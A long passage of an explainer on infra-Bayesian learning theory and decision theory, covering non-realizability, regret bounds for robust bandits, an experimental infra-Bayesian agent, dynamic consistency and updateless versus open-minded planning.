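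Walley's model also falls outside the theorem, because the coin's bias can take infinitely many values. As the tosses accumulate, every prior in his set concentrates on the same bias, and the range of probabilities for the next toss narrows towards a single value, such as 0.7. The agent can begin with no opinion and lose nearly all its ambiguity without replacing its original priors.

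## Can it learn when no hypothesis describes the world exactly?

Every learner considered so far had the truth among its hypotheses. The coin planner allowed for every bias from 0 to 1, so one of its hypotheses was right as long as the tosses were independent and the bias stayed the same. If the tosses follow some other pattern, none of its hypotheses describes the coin exactly. Learning theorists call this *non-realizability*. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a framework for dealing with this problem.

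### Why Bayesian guarantees need a true hypothesis

A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true hypothesis any positive probability. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions eventually match what it observes under the policy it follows. The theorem does not apply if the true hypothesis has probability zero.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) considers a Bayesian who assumes that a coin's tosses are independent and that every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, this estimate settles at 1/2, which is at least the right frequency. But suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, with each run twice as long as the last.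 After the first seven tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight tosses are all tails. At the end of every run, the agent favors the side that just came up and the coin switches to the other, so the estimate never settles.

Good performance on every hypothesis in a class also does not guarantee good performance outside it. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that sees one bit per round and chooses between an action with loss 0 and one with loss 1. Under all its hypotheses, the bits are random and independent of earlier rounds. Its policy is to take the action with loss 1 as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the other action once the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis, the pattern soon breaks, and the policy's total loss is at most about 2.2. If the bits actually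 alternate forever, the agent incurs a loss of 1 every round.

An agent acting in the physical world can hardly avoid non-realizability, because the world is far more complex than any model the agent could run and contains the agent itself. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that other agents cause a similar problem. Suppose two players each try to learn the other's strategy from the same class of strategies. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, and if one player uses such a strategy, none of the other player's hypotheses is true.

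A reader of Gelb's post objected that an agent may not need to simulate the truth to find it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every two points are linked or the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both sizes are very hard to compute in general. But a learner that can choose the network can identify the function with one query, by linking all n points to each other. The first size is then n and the second is 1. The reply was that such cases are rare and contrived. It is very unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

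### A hypothesis that leaves part of the world open

An agent can instead use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose it must guess each bit in an endless sequence and earns 1 for every correct guess. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the agent could compute. No exact hypothesis available to the agent is true, but the agent can use the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0, which leaves the odd-numbered bits unspecified. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions over sequences in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. It is true because the set contains the true distribution.

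The hypothesis is also useful. If the agent guesses 0 on every even-numbered bit and tosses a coin for each odd-numbered bit, it is right three quarters of the time on average, whatever the odd ones are, as long as they do not depend on its coin.

A Bayesian who assumes independent draws with a fixed bias can do much worse. Suppose the odd-numbered bits all happen to be 1 and the even-numbered bits are all 0. Before each odd-numbered bit, the agent has seen equal numbers of 1s and 0s, so it has no preference. Before each even-numbered bit, it has seen one more 1 than 0, so it guesses 1 and is wrong every time, although its estimate of the overall frequency is correct.

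A Bayesian with a better prior can learn the rule. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian method whose prior covers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. The *Performance guarantees* essay reports that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that it learns to predict the even-numbered bits, whether or not a program could generate the odd ones. Whether it would also succeed if each even-numbered bit were only probably 0 was still an open question. A Bayesian can therefore sometimes learn without realizability, but the proof is difficult even for this simple regularity, and Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute.

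Gelb gives an example in which the part left open is another agent's choice. Omega can ask Bob either of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob can decline to answer, but if he answers, he gains 1.1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong. He assumes that his answers affect neither the truth nor Omega's choice of question. Under any single prior that fits this assumption, at least one answer has an even or better chance of being right, so he bets. But Omega can foresee his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his expected payoff is 1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475.

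An agent whose hypothesis includes every way Omega might choose finds that any fixed pair of answers has a negative payoff in the worst case, so it declines the bet. It could do better by tossing a coin to choose its answer, if it had a coin that Omega could not predict. It would then be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, giving the bet an expected value of 0.05.

### What counts as learning?

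An agent that knows only about the even-numbered bits cannot match one that knows the whole sequence, so it needs to be judged by a fairer standard. The *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (Gelb, 2025) sets out such a standard. The post is part of a series that Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend over their own as an introduction.

A hypothesis H assigns to each policy π a set H(π) of distributions over complete histories. The value of a policy under H is its worst case:

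V_H(π) = min over P in H(π) of E_P[u].

The policy's regret is its shortfall from the best worst case that any policy could achieve:

Reg(π, H) = max over π′ of V_H(π′) − V_H(π).

Gelb uses losses rather than utilities, which reverses the signs. In the bit example, the best worst-case value is 3/4. An agent that achieves 3/4 has no regret under the even-bit hypothesis, even if the odd-numbered bits were all 1 and a cleverer agent would have noticed this.

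Let u be the discounted average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let δ be the discount factor. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a policy π_δ for each δ such that, for every H in the class,

Reg(π_δ, H) → 0 as δ → 1.

A more patient agent loses a smaller share of its total payoff while finding out which hypotheses hold, so its regret can approach zero as its patience grows. But some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. For example, if first move A leads to permanent bliss and first move B to permanent misery under one hypothesis, and the reverse is true under another, no policy does well under both. Irreversible mistakes cause the same problem in ordinary learning theory, and using sets of distributions does not remove it.

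### Why average over hypotheses and take the worst case within each?

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold many such hypotheses and give each a prior probability ζ(H). Its infra-Bayesian regret is the average

Σ ζ(H) · Reg(π, H).

The best achievable value under each hypothesis does not depend on the agent's policy, so minimising this average is the same as maximising Σ ζ(H) · V_H(π), the weighted average over hypotheses of the policy's worst-case value within each.

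Gelb proves that an agent that minimises average regret learns every hypothesis in a countable learnable class if it gives each one positive probability. Because the class is learnable, some policy has regret that tends to zero under every hypothesis, so its average regret also tends to zero. If the optimal agent failed to learn some hypothesis H, its average regret would repeatedly return to at least some fixed positive amount times ζ(H), the probability it gives H. The other policy would then have a lower average regret, so the agent's policy would not be optimal.

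Readers of Gelb's series found the mixture strange. They asked why the agent is justified in assigning probabilities to hypotheses if it cannot assign them to what happens within a hypothesis. One reader suggested using a set of priors at both levels and minimising the largest regret.

One of the theory's developers replied that the class does not contain the true description of the world, but probably contains a rougher one that is accurate in what it specifies. An agent could start with a prior that favours simple but intractable hypotheses, then replace each with a rougher one it can handle. The prior's weights also have a practical purpose, because complex hypotheses take longer to learn and the agent should accept more regret on them. The developer added that the theory does allow ambiguity about the hypotheses themselves, and that the published bounds apply to every hypothesis in the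 class without a prior.

This is a reasonable defence of the weights as a way to allocate effort. It is less convincing if the weights are meant to be degrees of belief, since several hypotheses can be true of the same world. A low average regret also guarantees less about hypotheses with small weights. If an agent's average regret is 0.001, its regret could be as high as 0.1 under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01.

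### How fast can an agent learn?

The best-developed results concern *robust bandits*. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an option, called an arm, and sees an outcome that determines its reward. A hypothesis gives each arm a set of outcome distributions. In every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis gives the chosen arm, and this choice may depend on the whole history. Total regret is T times the best guaranteed reward per round, minus the agent's expected total reward.

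The *Performance guarantees* essay proves that a simple method works when the number of arms is finite. The agent plays the arm with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often. The adversary can make a poor arm look good only by giving good rewards on it. Once those rewards stop, the arm's average falls below what the best arm guarantees, and the agent switches to another arm. The essay also reports that Kosoy has proved learnability for worlds with a finite number of hidden states, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does.

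Kosoy also obtained regret bounds for cases where there may be too many arms to try one by one, but linear equations connect the hypothesis to the outcome probabilities. Her bound on total regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth. She has also reported a bound that grows only logarithmically if the best arm beats the others by a suitably defined gap.

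Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, state her √T bound as

Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W·T),

up to logarithmic factors. Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. R measures how sensitive the equations are to small errors, and s depends on the angle at which the set of allowed distributions meets the edge of the set of all distributions. The numbers of arms and outcomes do not appear. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z, as in the standard theory of linear bandits.

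Their main contribution is a general theory based on a quantity that measures how much regret the agent may suffer while its observations fail to distinguish the possible hypotheses. If this quantity shrinks as a power of the allowed estimation error, and the agent can estimate well enough, its regret grows at most as T raised to some power less than 1. If the quantity shrinks more slowly than every power of the error, no algorithm achieves such a rate. The upper and lower bounds on regret can be far apart. For instance, when the quantity shrinks as the square root of the error, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is only of order √T, ignoring the regret due to estimation.

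The agent's estimates can be too optimistic even when they agree with a true hypothesis, a problem with no counterpart in the ordinary theory. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. If the actual average is 0.8, the agent can keep predicting 0.9 without contradicting the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy correct for this with a simulated betting market, which has a bettor for each hypothesis and an extra, pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the forecasts of reward are too high.

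An agent with low regret on every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If "every even-numbered bit is 0" and "every bit is 0" are both true, the agent must learn to guess nearly every bit correctly.

Appel and Kosoy also cover robust Markov decision processes in which the agent does not know the sets of transition probabilities in advance. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT) if total rewards stay on a fixed scale. An earlier bound was of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3), with one factor of H due to a different reward scale. If one puts both bounds on the same scale and ignores constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions.

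### What can the agent compute?

Appel and Kosoy give algorithms that are not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves a √T rate for these decision processes. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm for a class of robust bandits with infinitely many arms. Its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T for this class, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits.

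The assumptions are narrow. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome. The set of solutions must not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the outcome ball, because a tiny error in the equations could then greatly change which outcomes are possible.

The agent records the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen as an ellipsoid. It gives each arm a worst-case score that penalises outcomes far from this ellipsoid, then plays the arm with the best score. The ellipsoid starts small, so the scores tend to be too high. Either the chosen arm does about as well as its score, or the outcomes depart from the record and the agent learns from them by enlarging the ellipsoid before choosing again. The number of these enlargements grows only as log T, which keeps the total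 regret low.

Small changes to these assumptions make finding the best arm NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. This means that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations that define the hypotheses are slightly more complicated. The simplex is an ordinary case, because it is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. If the list of arms is short, however, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits is efficient and achieves the √T rate.

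Kosoy and Pathak say that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved their T^(2/3) bound to √T, and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs with their guidance.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set. Its choices in four two-armed bandits then exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian.

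In the next test, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward. At worst, its chance of reward in a round is 0.3 below the better arm's, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always plays the first arm. The classical agents in this test were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, and that neither kind of agent learns anything here.

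The most informative test involves a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky worlds in one set and guards against the worse of them, while the Bayesian agents give risky worlds a prior probability. The table shows regret relative to an agent that knows the true world.

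| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesians in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. With a prior of 1% in mostly risky worlds, its median regret was almost as high, at 595.2.

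The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a good prior to avoid catastrophe, but it does badly when the world is safe. The figures imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. A median regret of 39.6 therefore means the agent played the worse arm 99 times out of 100. In a risky world only the better arm is dangerous, so the agent treats an arm's good results as a reason to avoid it.

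The Bayesian's failure required an extremely bad prior. In a risky world, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other. A Bayesian that knows which arm pays more often will play it only if it thinks the chance of a risky world is below 4%. The Bayesian's hypotheses also always included the true world, with a probability of at least 1%. The experiment therefore tests how an agent copes with a bad prior and a short lifetime, not with non-realizability.

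The last test is Newcomb's problem. The open box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the open one. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the closed box is worth 10a on average, and taking both is worth 11 − 10a. Taking only the closed box is better when a is above 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. As with Parfit's hitchhiker, an updateless agent with a single prior would calculate the same values.

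The study, a workshop proof of concept, shows that a computer can store, update and act on these beliefs in small problems, but not that the beliefs help an agent whose hypotheses are all inexact or one that must plan several steps ahead. Aryal and colleagues list as future work multi-step decisions, large classes of hypotheses and continuous states. They also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

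### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A hypothesis that gives every policy the same value doesn't affect an infra-Bayesian agent's choice, because the agent averages over hypotheses and this one adds the same constant to every policy's total. It also causes no regret. For example, an agent that gives a probability of 99% to a hopeless world, in which it gets nothing whatever it does, and only 1% to the even-bit hypothesis still guesses 0 on the even-numbered bits. If the agent instead put all its hypotheses into one large set, it would have the same problem as the doctor choosing between two treatments. Every plan would have the same worst case, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

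The reply deals with despair about the world as a whole, but the agent still assumes the worst about whatever each remaining hypothesis leaves open. It can therefore do much worse than it needs to, as the infra-Bayesian agent did in the safe worlds.

A less obvious problem is that low regret only guarantees the agent a minimum, so when things go better than the worst case, it can waste the surplus. Suppose the agent in the bit example guesses every odd-numbered bit correctly. It could then get half of the even-numbered bits wrong on purpose and still be right three quarters of the time, with no regret under the even-bit hypothesis. The *Performance guarantees* essay illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns but expects everything else to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, none of its hypotheses explains its good luck,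 and it can touch the stove and still do as well as it was guaranteed.

A low-regret agent can waste less when its hypotheses predict more of the good outcomes. Suppose that an agent loses 10 for each 1 in a sequence of bits, and loses 1 more whenever it takes a certain pointless action. A bit is 1 exactly when no square number above 1 divides its position, which is true of about 61% of positions. An agent that takes the pointless action every time loses about 7.1 per round. If its only hypothesis is that anything can happen, the worst case is a loss of 10 per round, so it has no regret. Adding the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0 lowers the worst case to about 6.7, even though that hypothesis describes the sequence only roughly. A low-regret agent can then no longer take the pointless action every time.

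One proposal is to add hypotheses that limit how bad the unexplained part of the world can be, such as the hypothesis that events unrelated to the stove cause an average loss of at most 0.1. The essay objects that this average must be taken over some time period. Over any fixed period, a long enough run of bad luck will refute the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on the discount factor, and the class of hypotheses may no longer be learnable. For example, to test the hypothesis that a stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life being burned.

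## Should an earlier plan bind an agent that now knows more?

Minimax risk and infra-Bayesian regret both score a policy by its value before any evidence arrives. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether that earlier standpoint should still govern the agent's choice once it has seen the evidence. The answer may also depend on whether the agent has made an observation it expected and planned for, or has instead discovered a possibility it had never thought of, proved a new theorem, or found a mistake in its prior.

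### The earlier agent's interest in the plan

People often defend dynamic consistency by arguing that agents without it can be exploited, as when the trader in the urn example profits from a naive agent's reversal. This is a good reason for an agent to foresee its own changes of mind, but a sophisticated agent also foresees them, without carrying out the plan it originally ranked highest.

A better argument starts from what the agent wants before the report. It values the plan to bet on black at 2/3 and expects only 1/3 if it decides afresh, so it would make its later self bet on black if it could. Wei Dai argued along these lines in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by Martín Soto. If a sophisticated agent could rewrite its own decision procedure before learning how the coin landed in counterfactual mugging, it would turn itself into an agent that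 pays, so it would not keep the procedure it has. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and they sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory.

The standard reply is that an agent can be better off being irrational, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, Stormy knows of an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmail. If she threatens him, he does better to pay than to refuse and expose them both. Donald would gain from being the kind of person who refuses, because Stormy would not threaten him if she knew he would refuse. But that doesn't make refusing rational once she has threatened him. Similarly, the urn agent's earlier wish that its later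 self bet on black does not by itself give the later self a reason to do so.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the reason for keeping to the plan as something outside decision theory, like cooperation with one's past self. This leaves the recommendations unchanged but makes them easier to accept. An agent that pays Omega is then like someone keeping a promise, and it doesn't have to believe that paying will benefit it now. The norm also becomes weaker, because a person can have good reasons to break a promise.

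### Why should the earlier standpoint win?

Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction to infra-Bayesianism gives a coin example in which an agent that has seen heads should say "tails", because of what it would have earned if the coin had shown tails. One reader objected, asking why the past self, who insists that the answer matters, is right and the present self, who is indifferent, is wrong. The argument could equally count against dynamic consistency.

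Kosoy answered that Bayes' rule faces the same challenge, since priors are subjective and someone could equally ask why an agent should use the rule to derive its present beliefs from its past ones. She suggested imagining a past self that could enforce its opinions and would want all its successors to act optimally by its own standards. They would do so by following Bayes' rule if the past self had a single prior, or her update rule if it had an infradistribution. She added that learning theory measures regret from the prior, so an algorithm designed to have low regret should stay consistent with the prior.

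The comparison with Bayes' rule only partly succeeds. With a single prior, an agent that considers the whole plan usually makes the same choice as one that considers only the remaining branch, so a Bayesian seldom has to decide which approach to follow. A max-min agent does have to decide, because the two can lead to different choices even in a simple urn problem. Kosoy's point about regret is a good reason for the designer of an algorithm to want consistency, but the designer chooses before the coin lands, and the question here is what the agent should do afterwards.

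Some plans also require an agent to make choices that are hard to defend. A doctor who followed the minimax-regret plan in Stoye's trial would choose the treatment with the far lower recovery rate, and could defend that choice only by saying that the rule had looked best before the trial.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Mark Machina rejected the assumption that a risk becomes irrelevant once it is over. He argued that the risks an agent has borne can affect what it wants now, much as having eaten lunch affects whether it wants dinner. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a fair coin than simply give the treat to either child. Her daughter wins the toss. If the mother ignored the toss and judged afresh, she would want to toss again, and would go on tossing forever. Instead, she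 gives her daughter the treat because her son has had his chance.

Machina's reply works well for the mother but is harder to apply to the urn. The son's lost chance makes the result fair, and fairness still matters after the toss. An expected-utility theorist can accept the example by counting "gets the treat after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "gets the treat". In the urn case where a yellow ball would have paid 1, the chance of that payment made the agent's plan a hedge, but the hedge no longer protects the agent after the report "not yellow". The agent then has a reason to bet on black only if it still cares about the guarantee its earlier plan provided.

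Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, defends a middle position. She argues that an agent that carries out every plan it found optimal beforehand is indistinguishable from a Bayesian. A commenter made a similar point in the 2014 exchange about the mysterious coin. Bade allows one exception to consistency so that different attitudes to ambiguity can show in behaviour. The agent carries out its best plan if the plan does not randomise, but it does not adjust its preferences after learning the outcome of an independent randomising device.

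Suppose the agent can bet on black, bet on yellow or take a sure 0.2. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning. But once the coin selects black, the agent in Bade's theory still values that bet at 0 and takes the 0.2. It would have kept to a plan that involved no coin toss, such as betting on black after learning "not yellow". Bade argues that information is generally valuable to such an agent, so the agent avoids the main drawback of prior-by-prior updating.

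### Which contingencies did the agent foresee?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, accepts the norm but thinks economists have tested it wrongly. A plan covers only the contingencies the agent foresees, so he would require the agent's earlier preferences to agree only with those it expects to have in these contingencies, not in others that a theorist has chosen. If the agent expects to prefer one act to another whatever it learns, it should prefer that act now.

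Hill's example is about an investor in a drug company, but its payoffs match those of the urn. Suppose the agent thinks it may hear whether the ball is yellow or hear nothing. With Hill's numbers, it gives "nothing" a probability of 2/3 and "yellow" a probability between 1/12 and 1/6. If yellow pays 1, the agent expects to prefer red after hearing "not yellow" and black after hearing nothing. Because these preferences conflict, consistency allows the agent to rank red and black either way beforehand.

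Hill builds the agent's set of priors by combining the probabilities of the three messages with the beliefs it would hold after each. The set leads to both of Ellsberg's preferences:

| Bet | Lowest value under Hill's set |
|---|---|
| Red | 5/18 ≈ 0.28 |
| Black | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 7/18 ≈ 0.39 |
| Black or yellow | 19/36 ≈ 0.53 |

This is more than the rectangular hull could achieve, but both constructions allow the probability of red to differ from 1/3, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. In Hill's set, it ranges from 5/18 to 17/36. If the agent respects that fact and thinks it has a 1/3 chance of hearing the report whatever the colour of the ball, the conflict returns. It values betting on black in every case at 2/3 and switching to red after "not yellow" at 5/9, so it plans to stay with black, but after prior-by-prior updating it switches to red.

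Hill also considers an agent that knows it will be told only whether the ball is yellow. He proves that if the agent is consistent, its priors must be rectangular, and no rectangular set for this report produces Ellsberg's preferences. He infers that an agent with those preferences must expect some other kind of information. This inference assumes that the agent is consistent. Someone who knows the report is coming and still has Ellsberg's preferences is inconsistent by Hill's test as well as the usual one.

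His argument is stronger when an announcement surprises people, as it did in the Rotterdam experiment. By Hill's standard, the 17 averse subjects who gave up their hedge there did not violate dynamic consistency, because they had never planned for that message.

Hill reaches a similar conclusion about paying to avoid information. In his analysis, an agent that is consistent about the contingencies it foresees turns down information only if accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to receive.

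### Possibilities the plan left out

An agent can also discover a possibility it had never conceived of. This differs from having given the possibility a probability of zero, because an agent that did so would bet against it, while an unaware agent has no view about it. Bayes' rule cannot handle such a discovery, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind.

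*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that when an agent becomes aware of something new, the relative probabilities of the events it already knew about should stay the same. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) illustrates this rule with an urn from which the agent expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue ball with 1/4 and some unknown colour with 1/4. When a green ball turns up, red must remain twice as likely as blue, but the rule does not fix the probability of green.

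That gap can affect which plan the agent should choose. Suppose the agent with the 90-ball urn learns that it may also contain white balls, and that white would win a bet on red. Yellow still pays 1 whichever bet the agent makes. Let white have probability w under every prior, and reduce the other probabilities in proportion. Betting on black is then worth 2/3 · (1 − w), and betting on red is worth 1/3 + 2w/3. Black is better if w is below 1/4 and red is better if it is above, so an agent can follow reverse Bayesianism and choose either. Its original ranking does not settle the choice, because it covered only acts defined on three colours.

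Some philosophers reject even the requirement about ratios. Anna Mahtani, and separately Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argued in 2021 that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Someone who learns that an urn contains a trick ball may reasonably revise her beliefs about the rest of its contents. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) worked on a more general theory in which a discovery can also rule out states the agent used to think possible.

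Schipper shows that a small doubt about the prior can upset the rule. An agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives an event probability 1/2, and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3. She acts on the prior she has the most confidence in. She then becomes aware of a new distinction, and there are many ways to extend each prior to cover it. If her 90% divides equally among ten extensions of the first prior, each gets 9%. If her 10% also stays on a single extension of the second, she now has the most confidence in that extension, so she acts as if the event had probability 2/3.

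The jump occurs because she acts on one prior and ignores the others. If she averaged over all of them, her probability for the event would be about 0.52 both before and after. In a preliminary note, Schipper offers the procedure partly as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism and partly as an extension of it to discoveries large enough to undermine an agent's reasons for its original prior.

### Keeping the standpoint but revising the prior

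An updateless agent is supposed to keep following the plan that was best at the start, so it needs its own rule for what to do when it discovers a new possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, compare two such rules. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and follows its old plan. An *open-minded* agent asks which prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the new possibility, and then follows the plan that is best under that prior.

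Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare regardless, and dares if she would swerve in response. A crazy predictor always dares.

| Alice's policy | Payoff against a normal predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
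| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 |

If p is the probability of a crazy predictor, always daring is worth −10p and giving way is worth −1. Alice should therefore give way if p is above 1/10. But suppose crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She plans always to dare, but then the predictor dares, which surprises her and makes her think of crazy predictors for the first time.

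A closed-minded Alice crashes if the predictor is crazy. An open-minded Alice asks what p should have been from the start. If she decides on 1/2, daring had an expected value of −5, so she swerves. She is still updateless about what she has observed. If she decides on 0.05, she dares, because −0.5 is better than the −1 from swerving. She will then certainly crash, because a normal predictor who foresaw her daring would already have swerved.

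Being open-minded can leave Alice open to exploitation. If a normal predictor knows that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They also describe a version of open-mindedness that returns to the old plan whenever revising it would allow exploitation. When p is 1/2, that version accepts a plan worth −5 under Alice's revised prior. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable, which seems right if she trusts the revised prior. Being exploited loses her 1 against a normal predictor, while refusing to revise loses her 9 against a crazy one.

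An open-minded agent may still decide to close its mind later. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons: following a fixed plan takes less computation, the agent expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse, or others would respond better to a fixed plan, perhaps because they could simulate it more easily.

Soto doubts that this removes the trade-off. If Alice lets her action depend on what she learns, she can avoid a crash, but she also gives others a way to influence her. He was writing about bargaining between superintelligent AI systems. Each might commit early to being aggressive because it fears that further thought would weaken its position. If both do this, they end up in the conflict each hoped to avoid.

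Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. He described learning as responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so the information cannot do any harm. Soto accepts this description but replies that the agent must still decide which of its actions should depend on which information, and no rule does this well for every prior. In the game of Chicken, for example, the threshold is p = 1/10, so a driver who started with p = 0.05 keeps daring and one who started with p = 0.2 gives way. Two stubborn drivers who each underestimate the other will crash.

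Soto shares the intuition that an agent should plan from its prior, but he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complicated environments because their early beliefs trap them. He offers no measurements to support this. Another commenter defends open-mindedness by arguing that when an agent has specific reasons to think staying open-minded will hurt it, the open-minded rule can lead it to adopt a fixed plan. Without such reasons, the commenter argues, there is no reason to assume that the harm outweighs the benefit.

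### Should an agent ignore a theorem it has proved?

Omega could base counterfactual mugging on a mathematical fact. Suppose it asks the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and pays the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd and it predicts that the agent would have paid on an even digit. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2 and values a policy of paying at $4,950. If it then calculates that the digit is even and updates on the result, it will refuse to pay. By its earlier standards, it would have done better to ignore the calculation when choosing.

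An agent can't ignore every calculation, because it has to calculate the value of each plan to compare them. One simple answer is that it should calculate what it can before it chooses, as a commenter assumed in the 2014 exchange about the mysterious coin. Such an agent would refuse to pay the mathematical Omega if it could calculate the digit first. But its choices would then depend on its computing power, since an agent with the same priors and utilities that was too slow to calculate the digit would pay.

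A reader of Soto's post proposed the same division, in which the agent updates on computations but not on observations. This agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging. It loses money if mathematical muggings are common, but the reader doubted that they are, and the agent could sometimes make up for the loss by committing itself in advance.

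Soto raised three difficulties. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between what an agent computes and what it observes. He added that other agents might refuse to give up the advantages of ignoring what they had computed, and that an agent committing itself in advance might choose its commitment badly because it would not yet have thought much. The reader answered the first difficulty by saying that a prior over possible worlds and a specified channel for observations already define the distinction. This seems enough for an agent whose designer has fixed both, but it does not address the other two difficulties.

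Dai is less hopeful. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists problems that his updateless theory (UDT) raises. One is that agents can race to commit before thinking, just as they can before observing, and he says it isn't clear how to make the most obvious form of updatelessness about logic work. He writes that he is no longer sure the theory is on the right track and knows of no definitive solution to any problem on his list.

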